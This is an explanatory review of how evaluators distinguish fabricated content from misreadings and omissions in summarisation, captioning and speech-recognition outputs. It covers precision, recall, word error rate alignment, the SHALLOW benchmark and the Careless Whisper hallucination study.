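# Metrics that separate fabrication from ordinary error in evaluations of generative models

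## Fabrication, misreading and omission

Generative models are programs that produce text, sound or pictures in response to an input. For example, a speech recogniser turns a recording into a transcript, a captioner describes a photograph, and a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a text) can summarise a long document. All of them make mistakes, which evaluators usually report as one figure, either accuracy or, in speech recognition, the word error rate. That figure does not show how much of the error is fabrication, meaning content for which the input gives no basis, and how much comes from mishearing, miscopying or leaving things out. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built measures that count fabrication separately.

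Scoring a summary by the share of source facts it reports correctly does not detect fabrication. Suppose a news article contains ten facts and two programs summarise it. Summary A reports eight of the facts correctly and adds nothing. Summary B reports the same eight and adds two statements that have no source in the article, such as an invented quotation and an invented sum of money. Both summaries score 80%, but summary B also leads its readers to believe two things that the article gives them no reason to believe.

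### Support and truth

To tell the two summaries apart, an evaluator needs to check whether their claims are supported, meaning that some part of the input justifies them. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, compares one claim at a time with the input. The input may support the claim, contradict it, or do neither. Paraphrases and fair inferences count as supported.

A claim can contradict the source text and still be true in the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is true but contradicts the passage.

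Real summaries show the same gap between support and truth. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article, about the choice of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London, never gives the year of the election, but a model's summary correctly added "2016". Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, describe a plainer error, in which the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. With one invented variation (the year 2017), these cases cover every combination of support and truth.

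| Relation to the input | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Ebola vaccine approval in 2019 | Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street |
| Contradicted | Holmes has no real address | Ebola vaccine approval in 2021 |
| No basis | "2016" added to the election article | "2017" added to the same article |

The rows of the table cover faithfulness, the field's word for agreement with the input, and the columns cover factuality, which is agreement with the world. Ji and colleagues point out that some researchers treat the source itself as the "fact", in which case the two words mean the same thing.

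Researchers also disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus, but accepted additions that background knowledge supports if they make a better summary. Ji and colleagues found most of the literature more cautious, because nobody can verify such additions from the source. They also found that tolerance is low in summarisation and higher in open conversation, where users want engagement as well as accuracy. Counting is simpler under the strict rule, which treats "2016" as a fabrication even though it is correct, because a judge needs only the article to find it.

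Older papers use a different pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, but define them inconsistently, so results that use them need to be compared with care. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic if it misuses material from the document and extrinsic if it brings in material from elsewhere. The 2022 survey by Ji and colleagues calls it intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that shares three authors with the survey, counts anything inconsistent with the input as intrinsic, including unsupported additions, and uses extrinsic for inconsistency with the model's training data. An unsupported sentence in a summary is therefore extrinsic under the survey's definition and intrinsic under the benchmark's.

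### Four things an output can do

A misreading distorts something present in the input. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, checked automatic transcripts of conversations between young men from Bradford and Leicester, and found "Gurmukhi", the name of a script for Punjabi, rendered as "good monkey". Ji and colleagues give an example from text generation, in which a sentence puts a hotel in a high price range although its database entry lists a moderate one. Describing a red bus as blue in an image caption is the same kind of mistake. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Captioner*, use the term "hallucination ratio" for a similar measure, the share of mentioned details that the model detected but got wrong.

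An omission is something in the input that the output should have contained but does not. The Bradford and Leicester transcripts include an eleven-second gap where about fifty words of speech are missing. Outside verbatim transcription, at least, someone has to judge what the output should have contained. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare consultation transcripts with the notes a language model wrote from them. The doctors marked a missing sentence as an omission only if it was clinically relevant. In *Two Causes, Not One*, Si, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe asking a model whether there was a spoon in a picture of a person holding one. The model answered no. They class this as an omission, though it is also a false statement about the picture. A caption that never mentioned the spoon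 would be a clearer example.

Fabrication often occurs alongside other errors. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran recordings through Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. In one recording, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The transcript began "Take the bread and add butter", which misreads "pick" and omits "peanut". It then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", which corresponds to nothing in the audio. A second run on the same recording produced a different continuation, about dipping sticks in egg wash. *Beyond human ears*, a paper on software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, gives the example of notes that record examinations that never took place.

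Si and colleagues describe a model that reported a sink in a picture that contained a toilet but no sink. They attribute this to toilets and sinks appearing together so often in training pictures that the model mistook part of the toilet for a sink. On that account the error began as a misreading, but it still counts as a fabrication because the definitions compare output with input, regardless of what happened inside the model. In a less clear case, Maynez and colleagues classify a non-existent MP called "Zac Goldwin" as added material. The article is about Zac Goldsmith, and the name looks a lot like a botched copy, so two careful judges could reasonably label it differently.

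Abstention is a response that declines to answer or reports that the information is not available. Asgari and colleagues instructed their model to write "NOT MENTIONED" where the transcript lacked the relevant information. A captioner abstains if it notes that the lettering on a distant sign is too small to read, and a human transcriber abstains by marking a passage unintelligible. The speech system that Harrington and colleagues tested did not abstain in any of the 69 places where the researchers themselves could not make out the words. It supplied words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. Nobody knows how many of the 57 guesses were right, and the researchers left all 69 places out of their error count.

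### Two senses of "hallucination"

In the older sense, a hallucination is content that the source does not support. Liu and colleagues trace this use to 2019 research on machine translation, where the word meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Later, people began asking language models closed-book questions, which are factual questions to be answered without a document or search tool. There was no longer a source to check the answers against, and the word increasingly came to mean fluent statements that are false.

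Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for a strict form of the newer sense, which their audit found in only a minority of papers. They define a hallucination as a confident incorrect answer, which excludes answers that openly express doubt. Annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a hallucination-detection competition, followed a similar rule. They marked hesitant wrong answers as errors and kept "hallucination" for unsupported claims presented as fact.

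The number of hallucinations depends on which sense of the word is used. A summary of the Ebola article might contain four flawed statements: that the vaccine's brand name is Ervebo (true, but not in the article), that it takes three doses (false, and not in the article), that approval came in 2021 (a misread date), and that approval came "perhaps in 2021" (the same misreading with a hedge). Counting unsupported content gives four hallucinations. Counting confident errors gives two, the three doses and the unhedged 2021. Counting fabrications also gives two, but these are Ervebo and the three doses. A model that learned to put "perhaps" before every statement would reduce its confident errors to zero without getting any more facts right.

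Two groups have tried to fix the terminology. Bang and colleagues still define hallucination relative to a source, but for closed-book questions they treat the training data as that source. A model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is therefore wrong but not hallucinating. This definition is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know what the training data contain. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation name its reference, which could be a document, a database or a simulated world, and mark each claim as true, false or unknown against it. Naming the reference is good advice, but under their definition only a false claim makes an output a hallucination. If a model adds a claim that the reference neither supports nor contradicts, the claim is marked "unknown", so a count of hallucinations can miss the content that a count of fabrications is meant to capture.

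### Precision, recall and the denominator

Two standard measures distinguish summary A from summary B. Precision is the share of claims in the output that the input supports. Recall is the share of facts in the input that the output conveys. Fabrication lowers precision and omission lowers recall, but misreading lowers both. A third summary, C, reports eight facts correctly and misreads the other two, so it gets the same scores as a summary that reports eight facts correctly, omits two and fabricates two claims.

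| Summary | Claims made | Precision | Recall | Fabrications per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two facts missing | 8 | 8/8 = 100% | 8/10 = 80% | 0% |
| B: two inventions added | 10 | 8/10 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% | 20% |
| C: two facts misread | 10 | 8/10 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% | 0% |

Precision separates A from B, but B and C score the same on both measures. To distinguish invention from misreading, the judge must also label each unsupported claim as contradicted or as having no basis.

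Precision and recall can also be measured for image captions. In *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), a judge splits a caption into single propositions, and precision is the share that are correct when checked against the image and a reference description. Recall is the share of questions about the image that can be answered from the caption alone. For one image, the same 20 of 23 questions could be answered from each of three captions, but the captions differed in precision.

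A measure of omission can easily be mistaken for a measure of hallucination. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes an existing judge that checks whether a caption mentions a given object, such as a stain or an arch. A "no" from that judge means an omission. Using its scores to measure hallucination would also reward long-winded models, which mention more of everything. This is a real risk because Ma and colleagues saw correct and wrong details increase together as captions grew longer, and Si and colleagues found that a technique for reducing omissions produced more fabrications.

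Finally, a fabrication rate means little without its denominator, because the same system can have a low rate per claim and a high rate per report. If 2% of a system's claims are fabricated and the errors are independent, a summary of ten claims has about an 18% chance of containing at least one fabrication, and a report of fifty claims has about a 64% chance.

For clinical notes, Asgari and colleagues divided 191 hallucinated sentences by the 12,999 sentences in the notes, which gives 1.47%, and 1,712 omitted sentences by the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, which gives 3.45%. Omissions were nine times as common per note, but the omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage because the denominators differ. The doctors classed only 82 of the 191 hallucinated sentences as fabricated. The rest included wrong negations and wrong causes.

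*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, depending on the task and evaluation method. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between systems. But some studies count omissions as hallucinations, according to *Beyond human ears*, and readers can't tell how much of the spread comes from the systems unless each study reports its definition of hallucination and the denominator of its rate.

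### What a reader can notice

The practical difference for users is whether the output looks wrong. "Good monkey" in the middle of a conversation about Punjabi prompts a reader to go back to the recording, but a fluent sentence about softened butter gives no cue to check. Kim and colleagues give this as their reason for singling out confident errors.

*Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) reports a pilot experiment in which 89 people rated their trust in a translation system over five news passages, seeing a correct human translation after each one. The fourth passage varied by group. After a clumsy but broadly accurate translation, average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31. After a smooth translation with the wrong meaning, it fell by only 0.21, which the researchers could not distinguish from the change in the group that saw a good translation. The pilot used only one example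 of each kind, and the researchers did not check whether participants had realised from the human version that the smooth one misled them. It also tested fluent errors in general rather than fabrication specifically.

That last limitation matters because misreadings can also be fluent. Harrington and colleagues judged that about half of the wrong words in their transcripts made sense in context. About a quarter (26.5%) read plausibly and sounded like the speech but changed its meaning, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". The researchers had extensive phonetic training and access to the audio, but they still missed several errors in their first rounds of correction.

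## Counting inserted words in speech transcripts

Speech researchers have counted extra words separately for decades. A scoring program aligns the recogniser's output word by word with a reference, a human transcript of the same recording, and labels each mismatch. A substitution is an output word paired with a different reference word. A deletion is a reference word with no partner in the output, and an insertion is an output word with no partner in the reference. Insertion counts often miss fabrications because the way the program pairs words can cause invented content to be labelled as substitutions and deletions instead.

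### How the alignment works

There are many ways to line up two transcripts, and scoring programs look for the cheapest, meaning the one with the lowest total cost of mismatches. Fisher and Fiscus, in *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation* (1993), use the reference "the best of times" and the output "the test times". The program builds a grid with the reference words down the side and the output words along the top. As ruabraun (2020), in *On WER in ASR*, explains, it fills each cell with the lowest cost of reaching it from the cell above, to the left or diagonally up to the left. A step to the right uses up an output word alone, which is an insertion. A step down uses up a reference word alone, which is a deletion. A diagonal step pairs two words, at no cost if they match and as a substitution if they don't. If every mismatch costs 1, the grid looks like this:

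| | (start) | the | test | times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| best | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| of | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| times | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives the minimum edit distance, which is 2 here. The program then traces a minimum-distance path back to the start to identify the two errors. "The" and "times" match. "Test" can pair with "best", which leaves "of" as a deletion, or with "of", which leaves "best" as a deletion. Both paths contain two errors, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

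The word error rate adds up the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

For the example, this is (1 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 50%. WER can exceed 100% because a recogniser can add any number of words. *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* (Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) lists an extreme case from recordings of dinner parties. Someone said "o my god", and SALMONN, a speech recogniser built around a language model, produced "i am sorry i did not catch that could you repeat it". That is twelve wrong words against a three-word reference, or a WER of 400%.

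Most scoring programs give different weights to different kinds of mismatch. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, its scoring program sclite uses a weight of 4 for a substitution and 3 each for an insertion or a deletion. HTK's *Evaluating Recognition Results*, from the manual of a toolkit for building recognisers, gives 10, 7 and 7. These weights only help to select the alignment, and each error still counts as one in the WER. Under both schemes a substitution has a lower total than a deletion plus an insertion (4 against 6, and 10 against 14), so the alignment favours the substitution. Fisher and Fiscus confirm that NIST chose its weights for this purpose. The preference makes sense for misheard words. When a recogniser transcribes "nine" as "five", one substitution describes the error better than one lost word and one invented word.

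### From false alarms to insertions

Evaluators could test older recognisers, which handled isolated words, for something close to fabrication. *Recognition score* (1997), a section of a handbook by the European standards group EAGLES, defines a false alarm as a word the recogniser outputs when there is no specific input. If the recording contains no speech, evaluators count false alarms per second, and each one is certainly an error because there was nothing to recognise.

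In continuous speech, the output words usually carry no reliable link to particular moments in the recording, so a program has to use alignment to work out which output word belongs to which spoken word. Because alignment does not identify individual errors with certainty, the handbook replaces "false alarm" with "insertion" and includes insertions in the overall error rate. An insertion is therefore a weaker finding than a false alarm, since it shows only that a word was left over after the program chose the pairing with the lowest total penalty.

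American laboratories needed a common way to count these errors in the 1980s, when the defence research agency DARPA began comparing their systems. Pallett recounts in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests* that the laboratories had not agreed on scoring software when the tests began in March 1987. The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, collected programs from several of them and wrote a standard one. EAGLES's *Scoring method* (1997) recommended NIST's software for competitive assessment.

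Score reports from this period give two summary figures with similar names. Percent correct is the share of reference words that the recogniser got right, (N − S − D) / N, and ignores insertions. Accuracy also subtracts insertions, (N − S − D − I) / N, so it equals 100% minus the WER. Pallett warned that the two are not generally equal, and according to HTK's manual, accuracy is the more representative figure for many purposes.

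Percent correct ignores inserted words, so it can miss most of a recogniser's errors. In a sample report in ISIP's *Scoring*, a guide to reading such output, the recogniser got 1,082 of 1,084 reference words right, or 99.8%. It also inserted 37 words, which lowered its accuracy to 96.4%. These insertions made up nearly all of its errors, and 32 of them were the word "oh".

### Three transcripts with the same error rate

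The difference between the two figures is easiest to see with a short invented example. Suppose the speaker says "the nurse will call you back on Monday after lunch", which is ten words, and three recognisers make three errors each:

- Misheard: "the nurse will tell you back on Sunday after launch"
- Shortened: "the nurse will call you on Monday"
- Padded: "the nurse will call you back on Monday after lunch with your results"

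| | Misheard | Shortened | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletions | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Insertions | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| WER | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Percent correct | 70% | 70% | 100% |

The three transcripts have the same WER and the same accuracy. Percent correct is perfect for the only one that contains a fabrication, in which the patient reads that the nurse will have results. Reporting S, D and I separately distinguishes the fabrication here, but only because the invented words follow a perfectly transcribed sentence, which leaves no unmatched spoken words to pair them with.

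### Invented words without insertions

When a recogniser replaces speech instead of adding to it, the insertions disappear. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, give an example from Whisper, the OpenAI recogniser behind the invented recipe about softened butter. The reference reads "ripped ocean jumper" and the output reads "Thank you". Human annotators labelled this a hallucination. The alignment, however, pairs both output words with reference words and deletes the third:

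| Reference | ripped | ocean | jumper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | thank | you | (none) |
| Label | substitution | substitution | deletion |

WER is 100% and the insertion count is zero. Treating both output words as inventions would require three deletions and two insertions, for a total penalty of 15 under NIST's weights, compared with 11 for the alignment above. SALMONN's apology for not catching "o my god" is undercounted in the same way. All twelve words are invented, but the program pairs three of them with the three spoken words and reports nine insertions.

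The output contains the correct words, the substitutions and the insertions, while the reference contains the correct words, the substitutions and the deletions. Insertions minus deletions therefore equals the output length minus the reference length, whichever alignment the program picks. The alignment determines how many deletions and insertions are merged into substitutions, and the scoring penalties favor merging as many as possible. A wholly invented transcript with no more words than the real speech will therefore have no insertions.

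Pallett describes a simulation by Melvyn Hunt, a speech researcher in Ottawa, that measured the effect. Hunt generated errors at known rates in eight-word sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary and checked whether alignment recovered them. For a good recogniser it nearly did, with an estimated insertion rate of 2.46% against a true rate of 2.54%. For a very poor one, the estimates were far off:

| | True rate | Rate from alignment |
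|---|---|---|
| Words correct | 19.0% | 19.4% |
| Insertions | 100% | 73.2% |
| Deletions | 26.9% | 0.16% |

Almost all the deletions disappeared, along with about the same number of insertions. The percentage of correct words hardly changed, and Hunt suggested that it was a more reliable measure than the total error rate. Anyone studying fabrication therefore faces an awkward choice, because the measure least affected by bad alignment ignores added words.

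The weights given to each type of error can also change the number of insertions. In another example from Koudounas and colleagues, which they made up to test their measures, "She fixed her broken glasses" becomes "She fix broken lens with dragon spark". If every error counts as 1, two alignments tie at six errors. One has four substitutions and two insertions. The other has two substitutions, one deletion and three insertions, and it matches "broken" with "broken" as a human reader would. NIST's weights favour the second alignment, which totals 20 against 22 for the first. WER is 120% either way, but the number of insertions is two or three depending on the software.

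Better alignment helps to some extent. Fisher and Fiscus tested a method that pairs words by how similar they sound. They showed 13 speech experts 25 sentences that the old and new methods aligned differently, and the experts preferred the new alignment in 292 of 325 judgements. NIST's sclite can also align words by their start and end times, when available. The DARPA tests did not adopt time marks because the extra precision did not seem worth marking every word by hand. Both methods can still pair an invented phrase with a real one that takes up the same few seconds.

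### Insertions with speech behind them

The opposite mistake also happens, where an insertion reflects something the speaker did say. Word division is one cause. Koudounas and colleagues report a medical recording in which "i feel lightheaded" was transcribed as "i feel light headed". The alignment scores this as a substitution and an insertion, with a WER of 67%, although the only error is a space. Pallett mentions recognisers that output "max" and then "maximum" when the speaker said only "maximum". The extra "max" counts as an insertion, but it repeats part of a word the speaker said.

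The reference may also be wrong. If the transcriber leaves out a spoken word and the recogniser gets it right, the program counts an insertion. NIST's manual says that the precision of the scores depends directly on the accuracy of the reference. It also describes a partial remedy for mumbled words, which the transcriber can mark as optional so that the recogniser isn't penalised for including them or leaving them out. This works only for words that the transcriber noticed. In a NIST test of searching through spoken documents, the human-made closed captions had a WER of 10.3%, according to NIST slides. Not all of those errors will have been missing words, but a recogniser that inserts few words could easily appear to fabricate them when scored against captions like these.

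### Other ways of counting words

Several other measures use the same alignment or the same word totals. The insertion rate is the number of insertions divided by the length of either the reference or the output. The length ratio is the output length divided by the reference length, and needs no alignment. Precision and recall work as they do for summaries, but with words in place of claims and facts. If C is the number of correct words, precision is C / (C + S + I) and recall is C / N, which is the same as percent correct. Word information lost is one minus the product of precision and recall. The match error rate is the number of errors divided by the sum of correct words and errors, so unlike WER it cannot exceed 100%.

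| | Misheard | Shortened | Padded | "Thank you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions per reference word | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Insertions per output word | 0% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Length ratio | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.67 |
| Precision | 70% | 100% | 77% | 0% |
| Recall | 70% | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Match error rate | 30% | 30% | 23% | 100% |
| Word information lost | 51% | 30% | 23% | 100% |

The insertion rate and the length ratio flag the padded transcript but miss "Thank you". The length ratio can also hide insertions, because a recogniser that drops three words and invents three others gets a perfect 1.00. Precision falls to zero for "Thank you", but it would also fall to zero for a transcript that misheard every word, and it ranks the misheard transcript below the padded one. Word information lost is the least helpful here. It gives the padded transcript the best score because the three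 added words leave all ten original words intact.

The insertion rate easily turns into a claim about hallucination. For example, in *Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models*, Das, Laskar and colleagues (2026) define a "hallucination error rate" as the share of words that align with nothing in the reference, which is the insertion rate. Atwany and colleagues use the same term for the share of recordings whose transcript a language model classifies as a hallucination. The two rates are not comparable because their denominators and methods of identifying hallucinations differ.

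Das and colleagues first ran a small version of Whisper on Assamese, a language of northeastern India that it transcribes badly. It got no words right, and its WER was 201%. Insertions made up only 55.5% of the output, because the other 44.5% was paired with reference words and counted as substitutions. Neither figure is a good estimate of fabrication. Some outputs were long runs of the letter "d", which bore no relation to the speech whether they were counted as insertions or substitutions. Others were rough phonetic transcriptions in the wrong script, which the whole-word comparison counted as entirely wrong even though they followed the audio. After further training on Assamese recordings, insertions fell to 1.83% of the output. The recogniser had clearly improved, but the size of the drop is weak evidence of how much invention remained, because the WER was still 43.75% and many words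 were still counted as substitutions, some of which could be invented.

The paper also prints a formula for precision that leaves out substitutions, C / (C + I). By that formula, the misheard transcript about the nurse would score 100%. The reported precision of 59.6% is too low for this formula, given how few insertions there were, but it fits the usual version, which counts substitutions. Anyone reusing these measures should check which version the software computes.

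### SHALLOW

Koudounas and colleagues developed SHALLOW, a benchmark that gives each transcript four scores instead of one, with higher scores being worse. The lexical score measures added, changed and missing words. The phonetic score converts the transcript and the reference text to approximate pronunciations and measures how far apart they are. The morphological score combines differences in sentence structure with grammar, spelling and punctuation errors. The semantic score uses language models to estimate how much the meaning has changed. The researchers kept the four scores separate because a single number would hide the differences they wanted to expose.

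The lexical score is the one meant to capture invented content, which the paper calls "lexical fabrications". Its formula is:

LF = 0.5 × insertion ratio + 0.3 × substitution ratio + 0.2 × deletion ratio

The insertion ratio divides by the length of the output, while the other two divide by the length of the reference. Insertions get the largest weight because the researchers regard them as having the least basis in the audio, and deletions get the smallest because they add no false information. These weights depend only on the kind of error, whereas graders of live subtitles weight each error by how serious it is. If every output word is an insertion, and the words are not fillers such as "uhm", the score is 1. This can happen only when the reference is empty, because any reference word would pair with an output word. The rule therefore gives the worst possible score to words that a recogniser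 produces from silence or noise, where WER would require dividing by zero.

For recordings that do contain speech, the formula works less well. The paper's own table of examples, which the researchers made with GPT-4o, includes an invented phrase and a faithful paraphrase:

| | Invented phrase | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | They are playing chess outside | They joined us for dinner |
| Output | They are playing chess outside with magical stones | They came over to eat with us |
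| Substitutions | 0 | 4 |
| Insertions | 3 | 2 |
| WER | 60% | 120% |
| Lexical score | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Semantic score | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The paraphrase gets twice the lexical fabrication score of the transcript with the invented stones. The insertion ratio alone would rank them correctly, at 3/8 for the stones and 2/7 for the paraphrase, but four substitutions add 0.24 to the paraphrase's score and reverse the order. The transcript with the broken glasses and the "dragon spark" gets the same WER and lexical score as the paraphrase. The paraphrase's high WER is fair because a verbatim transcriber should not paraphrase, but it is unfair to call the difference a fabrication.

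Koudounas and colleagues report that the lexical score is highest for the examples they designed as lexical fabrications. However, the comparison they describe covers lexical, phonetic, morphological and semantic examples but not the paraphrases, which are the hardest test for this score.

The lexical score also barely separates wholesale replacement from a slight misspelling. In the table of real transcripts that includes SALMONN's apology, Whisper turned "o my god" into "thank you" and scored 0.27, while another recogniser wrote "a my gad" and scored 0.20. Without insertions the score can't rise above 0.3, so a completely invented transcript of the same length as the speech still scores lower than the dinner paraphrase.

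The phonetic and semantic scores capture some differences that the lexical score misses. "Thank you" gets 0.71 on the phonetic score and 0.67 on the semantic score, against 0.45 and 0.37 for "a my gad". The semantic score also rates the magical stones as worse than the paraphrase. But it measures change of meaning, whatever the cause. Replacing "He painted the fence" with "He destroyed the fence" scores 0.66, and dropping the "not" from "i can not rotate my neck" in a medical transcript scores 0.61, both more than twice the score for the stones. These errors are serious, but the first is a misreading and the second is an omission.

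The researchers' main finding is that these scores correlate less with WER when worse transcripts are included. They ran twelve recognisers on ten collections of English speech and computed rank correlations, which show whether two measures put results in the same order (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Among results with WER below 30%, all four scores correlated with WER at 0.68 or more. When they included results with WER up to 90%, the morphological correlation fell to −0.33 and the semantic one also turned negative, while the lexical one stayed above 0.44. They conclude that WER is a reasonable guide for good transcripts but hides the type of error in bad ones.

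That is convincing for the morphological and semantic scores, but less so for the lexical score, which had a 0.98 correlation with WER on the constructed examples. A score that gives the same three counts different weights will mostly repeat WER's ranking.

When the two metrics differ on real speech, the cause is not always clear. On GigaSpeech, a collection drawn from audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube, Whisper large-v3 and a recogniser called Canary had almost the same WER, 13.71% and 13.79%, but their lexical scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, were 13.41 and 5.31. Whisper's higher score does not necessarily mean that it fabricated far more. Even if all its errors had been insertions, the ordinary formula applied to the pooled word counts would give less than 7. The rest must come from averaging over clips, which lets a very short clip count as much as a long one, or from clips with empty references,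 which trigger the special case. If empty references are the cause, Whisper was inventing words where the reference has none, but the average alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

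## Labelling invented content in speech transcripts

Word alignment undercounts fabrication because it pairs invented words with spoken ones wherever it can. Since 2024, several groups have avoided this by labelling whole utterances. A person or a program decides whether the transcript of each short recording contains invented content, and the groups report the share of recordings affected instead of a share of words. Their rates range from about one recording in 7,000 to more than four in ten because they disagree about what counts as invented and have tested very different recordings.

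### Fluent and unrelated

In *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, Frieske and Shi (2024) narrowly define a hallucination as a fluent transcript that has no connection in meaning with what the speaker said. In one example, the speaker says "captain lake did not look at all like a london dandy now", and the output begins "will you let annabel ask her if she sees what it is". They distinguish hallucinations from phonetic errors, which follow the sound ("millimeter" becomes "miller made her"), and from oscillations, which repeat a fragment over and over.

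Their program labels a transcript as a hallucination if it passes three thresholds:

- WER above 30%, so the transcript is clearly wrong.
- Cosine similarity to the reference below 0.2. The program turns each text into a list of numbers, o for the output and r for the reference, and computes o·r / (‖o‖ ‖r‖). Texts with similar content score close to 1. Phonetic errors and oscillations usually keep enough of the original sentence to stay above 0.2.
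- Perplexity below 200. This is (1/P)^(1/n), where P is the probability that a language model gives the text and n is its number of words. Fluent text has low perplexity, so this threshold removes word salad.

Hallucinations were rare on clean audiobook recordings, so Frieske and Shi added a stress test. The program transcribes a recording and, if the WER is below 30%, adds a second of random noise to the beginning of the recording and transcribes it again. If the new transcript passes all three thresholds, the program counts a hallucination caused by the noise. If the WER of the original transcript is 30% or higher, the program checks that transcript directly and counts any hallucination as natural. A recogniser is susceptible if the noise causes many more hallucinations than occur naturally.

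To check whether the test worked, the researchers trained recognisers with known defects by adding recordings with the wrong transcripts to 360 hours of audiobooks. When every added recording had its own random transcript, noise at the start of the test audio made the recogniser hallucinate more. The same noise had little effect on a recogniser trained without the bad data. Their average word error rates (WERs) were fairly close, at 13.9% for the defective recogniser and 11.4% for the other. Another defective recogniser had a higher WER, 15.4%, but tended to repeat itself instead of inventing sentences. WER therefore did not rank the recognisers by how much they invented.

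The thresholds have not worked well on other data. Frieske and Shi chose them by inspecting the errors in their own experiments, and they found that the burst of noise was too weak to induce hallucinations in crowd-sourced recordings that were already noisy. Atwany and colleagues later compared the three thresholds with human labels and reported an agreement of 0.00. They call this raw agreement, which would mean the program and the human disagreed almost every time. It may instead be a score corrected for chance, where zero means no better than guessing. In either case the thresholds failed on that sample, and they also missed the "Thank you" that Whisper produced for "ripped ocean jumper".

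The definition also leaves out partial inventions. The padded message about the nurse, which ends "with your results", has a WER of exactly 30% and stays close to the reference in meaning, so the program would not flag it.

*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) gives the threshold method a firmer basis by tuning the thresholds on 1,950 hand-labelled outputs, 142 of which were hallucinations. It then uses the tuned thresholds to label the remaining data automatically. Hallucination rates for the two recognisers tested were low on the VoxPopuli collection but reached 20% on CallHome, which is noisier.

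### Careless Whisper

Koenecke and colleagues looked for invented phrases anywhere in a transcript, including those added to otherwise accurate sentences. Their recordings came from AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group without it. They cut nearly 40 hours of audio from 437 speakers into 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long.

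Whisper's invented text often differs from one run to the next, so the researchers ran every segment through it twice, in April and May 2023. They kept segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and the output was longer than the human transcript, such as a recipe that changed from softened butter to egg wash. They reviewed these by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187, or 1.4% of all segments.

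Whisper hallucinated in both runs on 125 of the 187 segments and in only one run on the other 62, producing 312 hallucinated transcripts, or 1.2% of all 26,280. The abstract's "roughly 1%" fits either the share of transcripts or the share of segments.

The true rate was probably higher. Koenecke and colleagues note that their method misses any invention that came out the same both times, and they did not count output in the wrong language. The length condition also excludes inventions that replace speech without making the transcript longer. For example, "Thank you" in place of three spoken words would not have reached the manual review.

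Hallucinations occurred in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the groups had the same underlying rate (p = 0.019). The gap remained when the researchers matched speakers on age, education and other characteristics, at 1.8% against 1.1%.

They suspect that pauses are responsible, since 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% for the control group. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Among speakers with aphasia, segments with hallucinations averaged 42.4% non-speech, compared with 40.6% for the others. In a regression that included several characteristics, a larger share of non-speech and a larger number of words both predicted hallucination.

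The researchers also judged what the invented text could do to a speaker or reader. They found at least one of three kinds of harm in 38% of the 312 hallucinated transcripts:

- Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%. One transcript added a "blood-soaked stroller" to a story about rescuing a cat.
- Made-up names, relationships or illnesses appeared in 13%.
- False authority, such as "Thank you for watching!" or an invented web address, appeared in 8%.

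These shares add up to 40% because some transcripts contain more than one kind. The paper's introduction rounds the total to "nearly 40%", and Atwany and colleagues repeat it as 40%. This is a share of the hallucinated transcripts only, and harmful inventions appeared in about 0.45% of all transcripts.

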